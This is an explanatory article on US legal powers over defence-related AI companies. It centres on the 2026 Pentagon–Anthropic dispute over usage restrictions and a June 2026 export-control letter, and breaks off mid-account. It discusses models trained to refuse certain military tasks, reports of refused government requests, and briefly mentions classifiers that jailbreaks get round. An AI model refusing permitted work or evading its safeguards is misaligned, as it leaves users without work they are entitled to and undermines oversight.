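# Government oversight of defence-related AI: whether and how states can make AI companies obey orders and accept inspection

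## How a state can compel a company

Government oversight of defence-related AI is the set of legal powers states use to find out what AI companies are building that could matter in war, and to direct, restrict or stop that work. Much of this law predates AI. Lawyers have borrowed from the law of government contracts, arms exports, workplace inspection and wartime emergency, and now apply it to companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text, images and code and can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models. In late 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so much of the argument is about American law.

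### Weapons software and general models

Some AI is military from the start. When a defence ministry orders a program to steer a drone or pick out tanks in satellite images, it writes the specification, pays for the work and tests the result, so it knows the product exists.

Armed forces can also use general models, which companies train with their own money for civilian customers. The skill that lets a model repair a customer's code also lets it find vulnerabilities in an enemy's network. Lawyers call products with both civilian and military uses dual-use. Overseeing these models is harder, partly because nobody specified the dangerous ability and the developer may learn of it only by testing the finished model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, gives a clear recent example. Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software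 vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, and its restricted release in April 2026 led a White House committed to deregulation to consider government review of models before release.

Arms law also works by lists. Officials can put a missile guidance unit on a list of controlled weapons, but listing a general-purpose AI model would also subject the office workers and students who use it to those controls. The European Union's AI Act leaves a different gap, because it exempts systems used solely for military purposes. Models are also easy to copy. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it, so a government that controls the developer does not necessarily control the model.

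### Six tools

The table sets out the main tools in the form they usually take where courts can overrule officials.

| Tool | Who issues it | Legal basis | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract term: a promise the company makes when it sells to the state | The buying agency, with the company's agreement | The agency's power to buy | The agency ends the contract, claims damages or buys elsewhere |
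| Reporting duty: an obligation to tell the government specified facts, on a schedule or after an incident | A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute | A statute | Usually a fine, then a court order to produce the information |
| Licence: permission without which an act, such as an export, is unlawful | An agency | A statute that forbids the act without permission | Going ahead is an offence, and the company may lose its other licences |
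| Inspection: officials, or people they appoint, examine premises, records, computers or models | An agency | A statute, and in the United States usually consent or a warrant | The agency asks a court to order entry |
| Stop order: a command to suspend, restrict or shut down a product | A minister or agency | A statute that sets out the grounds | Fines, and a court order to enforce the command |
| Court order: a judge's command | A court, when a government or private party asks | An existing right or duty in a statute, contract or constitution | Contempt of court: mounting fines, sometimes jail |

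Unlike the other means of compulsion, a contract term requires the company's agreement. A ministry can ask for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, but the company can decline to sell. The US government can then buy elsewhere or, more harshly, designate the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the company's products. Anthropic has fought such a designation in court.

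A licence requirement and a stop order can both block a release, but delay by officials affects different people in each case. Under a licensing law the company must wait for approval, so a short-staffed agency delays every applicant. A stop-order law lets the company release the model unless an official intervenes, and is therefore of little use without a reporting duty or a right of inspection to give officials enough information in time. Officials also need to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because no order to the developer can recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

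Legislatures have so far preferred disclosure rules to shutdown requirements. The nine laws, bills and industry frameworks that CSIS compared all call for developers to assess risks and publish a safety plan. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all dropped that requirement. Reporting duties are a weak check because the companies write the reports themselves.

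### What defence contractors already accept

Most of these tools already apply to firms that make missiles or handle secret data for the US government, and hardly anyone considers this scandalous.

A company that needs classified information must first hold a facility clearance, the US government's finding that the company as a whole can protect secrets. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) bars a company from applying for itself. A government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company must be organised under US law, operate from US territory and have a record of honest dealing, and any foreign ownership or influence must be slight enough to satisfy the responsible agency. Its senior manager and the officers in charge of security also need personal clearances.

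Inspectors come with the clearance. Under the security rules in the eCFR, the responsible agency reviews each cleared contractor repeatedly and decides for itself how often. It generally gives notice but may turn up unannounced, and it may examine employees and every area and container under the contractor's control. Between visits the contractor inspects itself at least once a year, and a senior manager certifies the result in writing. The contractor must also:

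- arrange private interviews between investigators and its staff;
- tell the FBI about suspected espionage or sabotage;
- report changes of ownership, suspicious approaches to cleared employees and any loss of classified material;
- after a cyberattack on a classified system, report at once and supply a sample of the malicious software if it has isolated one.

A contractor that refuses to take part in a review cannot keep its clearance. The agency can invalidate the clearance, which bars the firm from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. It can also revoke the clearance, after which the firm must return or dispose of its classified material. These threats are more serious than most fines for a company that depends on defence work, but they may matter little to an AI company with a huge civilian business.

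When the price of a contract depends on the contractor's costs, a standard clause gives government officials the right to audit the records supporting those costs and to inspect, at reasonable times, the plants where the contractor does the work.

Registration under the arms-export rules reaches further, because it applies even to companies that sell nothing to the government. Anyone in the United States who makes or exports defence articles, even once, must register with the State Department, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*. Manufacturers must register even if they export nothing. Registrants pay at least $3,000 a year, subject to some discounts. They must keep records for five years, make them available for inspection and copying at all times, and give 60 days' notice before selling the company to a foreign buyer. The State Department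 reported about 14,500 registrants in a Federal Register notice, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). It received about 22,500 licence applications in the 2022 fiscal year and says it carried out a little over 300 checks in a year on how buyers used the goods.

These rules would cover less of a frontier AI developer's work than one might expect. Registration is tied to defence articles, and a general model sold to the public ordinarily is not one. The rules also exempt firms that fabricate articles solely for research and development. Security reviews check whether a contractor guards classified information, not what its products can do. An AI company with a small cleared division could therefore pass every review while its commercial side trained a model that reviewers had no reason to ask about.

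### Why a president cannot simply give the order

American presidents often act through executive orders, which are mostly instructions to officials, though news reports sometimes treat them as laws. According to a 1957 House committee description repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, they generally govern the actions of government officials and agencies, usually affect private people only indirectly, and may have the force of law when they rest on power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president.

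The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills. Truman ordered the seizure in April 1952, during the Korean War, a few hours before a nationwide strike called by a steelworkers' union was due to begin. He told the Secretary of Commerce to keep the mills running, with the companies' presidents as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Court ruled eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found that neither authorized the seizure.

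The government's lawyers did not rely on a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president direct private industry for national defence and at that time included a procedure for taking property, but the lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had refused. The lawyers relied instead on the president's role as commander in chief, and the Court rejected that argument too. Black wrote that taking private property to keep production going was a job for lawmakers, even in wartime.

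Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same U.S. Supreme Court decision has had more influence on later courts. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on the position of Congress. It is strongest when he acts with congressional authorisation, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he defies the will of Congress.

A president can tell agencies to stop buying a company's model, or to test models that companies volunteer, but he needs a statute to make an unwilling company hand one over. Two federal actions of June 2026 illustrate the difference. The executive order on testing models before release set up only a voluntary framework, according to CSIS, while a directive of 12 June that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models rested on export-control law and was binding. The *Youngstown* limit still applies, but Congress has passed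 many broadly worded statutes, and a determined administration will usually look for one that can be read to cover AI. The legal dispute is then over how broadly the older statute can be read.

### When inspectors need a warrant

Even when a statute authorises an inspection, American inspectors cannot always enter a company's premises, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

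In September 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The inspector had no search warrant, so the firm's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the staff area. The safety statute allowed entry without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the statute was unconstitutional insofar as it did so.

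The warrant the Court required is not hard to get. Police who want to search for evidence of a crime must show probable cause to believe they will find it. For an administrative warrant, the agency need only show that it chose the business under a reasonable and neutral plan, such as a schedule based on the type of industry and how often each should be inspected. A judge can grant the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. The warrant also limits the search, which the majority thought particularly important where inspectors want documents, and nearly everything worth inspecting at an AI company is a document or a file. The three dissenters found the compromise incoherent because they thought the Constitution allowed no warrant without probable cause, and that routine inspections were reasonable without a warrant.

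Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot, jailed for up to six months and fined $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), because a business must have the chance to put its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized. This places little burden on the state, since an officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a simple written demand for records, and only a business that objects gets a hearing. An officer who reasonably suspects that someone will tamper with the records can guard them in the meantime. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought a quick look through a guest register was reasonable without these steps.

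Courts would therefore probably strike down a law that fined an AI developer as soon as it turned an inspector away, unless an exception applied. Consent and emergencies are both exceptions, and cleared defence contractors have in effect consented as a condition of their clearance. The contested exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. By the time of *Patel* the Court had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards.

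Congress might be able to add frontier AI to the four industries that the U.S. Supreme Court treats as closely regulated, which can be inspected without a warrant. The best support is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case in which the Court held that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, so an industry is not excluded merely for being new. But the *Patel* majority stressed that the four industries posed a clear and significant risk to the public in their ordinary operation, and it refused to count general business rules as close regulation. Even in a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest, needs to inspect without a warrant, and follows a programme regular enough to limit inspectors' discretion. Rory Little's SCOTUSblog analysis, *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*,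 read *Patel* as narrowing the exception. The argument that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify is decent, but the argument that it is already closely regulated is poor. Legislators who wanted inspections to survive a challenge would do better to include a warrant procedure, which would be a small concession.

### Which state gets to decide

The discussion so far assumes a single government, but a company could incorporate in the United States, keep its servers in Norway, employ most of its engineers in Britain and have users in a hundred countries.

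International law recognises several grounds on which a state may make rules, and the most relevant here are territory, nationality and effects. Norway has authority over the servers on its territory, and Britain has authority over the work the engineers do in Britain. The United States has authority over the company wherever it operates, because a company ordinarily has the nationality of the state where it incorporated. Each of the hundred countries can regulate what the company does to users on its soil, and many also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, though states disagree about how far this authority extends. All of these governments may have valid claims over the same model at once.

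In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, held that a state has wide freedom to apply its law to events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The US Code of Federal Regulations, for example, requires people abroad who must keep export records to produce them when an American official asks. But if a London office ignores the request, the official cannot go in and take the files. He needs British help, or he can act against what is within American reach, such as the company's bank accounts or future export licences.

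In the example, Norway can send police to the data centre and switch the model off, even if the United States objects. Britain can summon the engineers for questioning and order them to hand over passwords. The United States can fine the company, prosecute any directors who live there, and order them to bring a copy of the weights to the United States, but it cannot seize the servers in Norway. If Britain has passed a blocking law, which forbids companies to comply with certain foreign orders, the engineers may break British law by following the American parent's instructions. A country that has only users can block the service or bar local firms from paying for it. The effect depends on the size of the market. Losing the European Union would harm the company immediately, while losing a country with a few thousand subscribers might make little difference.

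## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term. The next day, the president told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the defence secretary announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Normally, a supplier that refuses a term only loses the contract. Anthropic sued in two courts. One struck down a designation made under one statute, and the other upheld a second designation, which the same official had made on the same day under a different statute. The two rulings are the best guide so far to how much pressure the US government may legally put on an AI company that refuses its terms.

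### The contract and its two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

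Defence customers agreed to a usage policy, a list of things they promised not to do with Claude. It was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov or switch the model off.

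In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring such language in every department contract for AI services. In practice, the department's lawyers are the first to decide which uses are lawful under the clause.

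Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A government will find this harder to accept, because he is partly objecting to the law itself.

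Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December to early March. The tone was polite, but two episodes alarmed the department. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to a court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the conservative news site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

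On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later counted the inconsistency between these threats against the government, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for military systems and the second that it was too important to lose.

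### What the Defense Production Act could have forced

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them ahead of its other work. Officials do this by issuing a priority order. A company capable of filling the order must normally accept it and make its other customers wait, and the Act protects it if those customers sue over the delay. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine. (The Act's powers to collect information are separate.)

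Congress passed this statute, so a priority order would have had a much firmer legal basis than President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The order's effect would have depended on what the government asked for.

**Delivery of an existing product** is the easy case. Claude Gov was already on sale and the department was using it, so a priority order could probably have made Anthropic keep supplying it and reserve computing capacity for military work. But Anthropic was not trying to leave, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. An order to deliver Claude Gov on the old terms would have given Hegseth almost nothing he didn't already have.

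Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its terms, and it is unclear whether Title I of the Defense Production Act could force it to. The Commerce Department's regulations under Title I let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, since all its customers accept some version of one. The government could reply that the phrase covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price and credit. It could add that the regulations let the Commerce Department override the exception, and that Title I separately allows the president to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. No court has decided whether any of this applies to a usage policy. The government's argument is reasonable, but it stretches a law about which customers are served first to cover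 how they may use what they buy.

If Anthropic had trained Claude to decline certain tasks, deleting a clause from the contract would not have changed that, and the department would have needed a retrained model. Title I of the Defense Production Act is weakest as a basis for ordering retraining. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so the government could give orders to Anthropic but could not stop its engineers from resigning. Anthropic could also argue that making it train a model to give answers it objects to is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The government's best precedent dates from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it did not normally make. But General Motors was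 already preparing to build them and never challenged the order in court.

Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so these questions remain open.

### From refusal to exclusion

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company.

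Hegseth's ban on commercial business went much further than a designation. Read literally, it would have stopped a cloud company that sells storage to the Army from renting computers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

Michael then wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two separate statutes. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

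Several civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had already begun cutting Anthropic off. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

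None of these measures legally obliged Anthropic to supply anything. They made refusal expensive, but the company could have kept its two exceptions indefinitely while selling to banks and hospitals. Hegseth declared in his post that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition. But the designation statutes don't empower the government to make a supplier stay. The government would have needed a binding contract or a priority order to do that.

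### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth's two designations rested on similar laws. Both let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases, but only after finding in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk differ by only a few words, but that difference largely determined the outcomes of the two cases.

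| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A provision that Congress enacted for the Defense Department in the 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology and related products that agencies buy |
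| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none, but the Constitution may | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the agency finds an urgent national-security need |
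| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The statutes led Anthropic to file separate lawsuits. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company that receives an exclusion notice under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there and in California on the same day, 9 March. The California suit also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial business, so Lin had a broader set of government actions to review.

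### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. It stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reported that she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Lin (2026) wrote that the injunction did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other AI companies.

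Her final judgment of 27 August began with the meaning of the word "adversary". She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in equipment, and noted that the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that argues openly about contract terms does not fit that description.

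The government's factual case had also weakened. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced sworn evidence that it could do neither, because it has no access to a model the department has installed, the model does not change by itself, and an update means training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered nothing to contradict this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that many defence software vendors could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having lost the department's trust.

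She also found procedural failures. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, although the law requires officials to tell Congress which ones they considered. Defence regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Lin applied the usual test for retaliation against free speech. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin thought the documents made the motive plain. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because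 the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under the usage restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk.

The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. This is a serious defence, because the designation followed the refusal and Amodei had been speaking publicly about AI safety for years by then. Lin rejected it largely because the government went ahead with the public punishment while private talks were still moving towards a deal. She also declined to apply the more lenient rules for a government's dealings with its own contractors, because barring private companies from trading with each other is not a purchasing decision. She said Anthropic would have won under those rules too.

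On due process, Lin held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted, unless there was a real emergency. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger the Fifth Amendment's protection, but damage to reputation together with the loss of a legal right does, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Advance notice would have mattered, she reasoned, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models before Hegseth acted.

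Anthropic also argued, citing the *Youngstown* steel case, that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that it had not shown this. The problem with Trump's order was that he issued it as retaliation and without due process. Agencies remain free to end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can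 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges suggested at the 19 May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's loss of trust might be enough to justify the exclusion.

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Writing for the court, Katsas relied on the plain meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court did not infer a requirement of bad motive from the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does,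 not why Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The same conduct could be lawful grounds for exclusion under section 4713 but not under section 3252, because section 3252 requires an adversary who subverts, while section 4713 requires only a person who manipulates. The majority made this comparison and saw no conflict with Lin's reading of section 3252.

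The textual argument is reasonable but broad. Every supplier that builds a limit into its product manipulates the product in this sense, including a drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports. The further requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security protects such suppliers, but courts defer heavily to the executive on that point. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show what threats Congress had in mind.

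The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic cannot watch or stop a model it has handed over, but it decides during training what the model will tend to refuse.

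The evidence that this had caused trouble was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited cases in which government requests were refused, but Anthropic had later resolved them. The refusals described in Lin's judgment happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. But the department's testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, and a commander might face those circumstances at a critical moment.

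The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On free speech, it found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. On due process, it held that Anthropic had received prompt notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Hegseth had invoked the urgent national-security exception, and the majority thought hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed his mind.

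The rulings are harder to reconcile here. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was narrower than the measures before Lin, and it looks more like a purchasing decision than a ban on all commerce with military suppliers does. But the same secretary made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, and the courts disagreed about his reasons. They also disagreed about whether the government had to warn Anthropic even if a warning might not have changed the outcome. Lin's answer seems better on that point, because a hearing is meant to give a decision-maker information he lacks, and the government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models.

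Henderson thought the government had read section 4713 much too broadly. She argued that Congress wrote it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that receives a demand from the secretary must agree or "risk being designated a national security threat".

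### Who should control the tool

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can tighten the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public has no such power over an AI company's chief executive. If each supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, American military policy would depend partly on which model an office happened to buy. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026) made this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

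Anthropic's best argument is that suppliers routinely decline terms. A maker of aircraft parts can refuse to certify them for loads they might not survive, and the people who trained a model know more than the customer about how it fails. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Hegseth had said that the department had many other vendors, so Anthropic could not impose its views on the military and could only decline to take part. This argument is weaker for surveillance than for weapons, because the surveillance exception rests partly on a political judgement about what the law should be. But a company may also have political reasons for not selling.

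These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Democratic control of the military is a good reason to insist on "all lawful uses" and to stop buying from a company that refuses, but it does not justify making the company lose unrelated customers. Claude's use inside other contractors' products is a harder problem, because a department that stops buying directly from Anthropic could still depend on it through a subcontractor. The government made this point to Lin, who replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors. Still, this risk of indirect dependence is the most persuasive reason for wanting something stronger than a cancelled contract.

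### Where the litigation stands

The section 4713 exclusion remained in force in November 2026, while Lin's permanent injunction blocked the other measures. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as a current obligation and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude in their defence work. It is uncertain how indirect a use the exclusion covers. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or as a general tool for writing software that ends up in a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those assurances concerned a designation that Anthropic has since defeated, so they do not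 settle how far the section 4713 exclusion reaches.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

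In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After Lin's August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the two appeals courts would disagree about Hegseth's motives, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

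## The export-control letter of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. Most customers had to wait 18 days, until Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in court at the time, but the Pentagon's measures had left it free to sell to the public. Lutnick went further by stopping a product already on public sale. He used a law written mainly for goods and technical know-how, and no court has decided whether he had the power to do so.

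### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against hackers. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards.

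Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

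Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter. It can also write privately to one company to require a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and public restrictions often followed. The June 2026 letter covered every foreign national, which no known earlier letter had done.

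The phrase "wherever located" brought in the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's definition, a company also exports technology or source code when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

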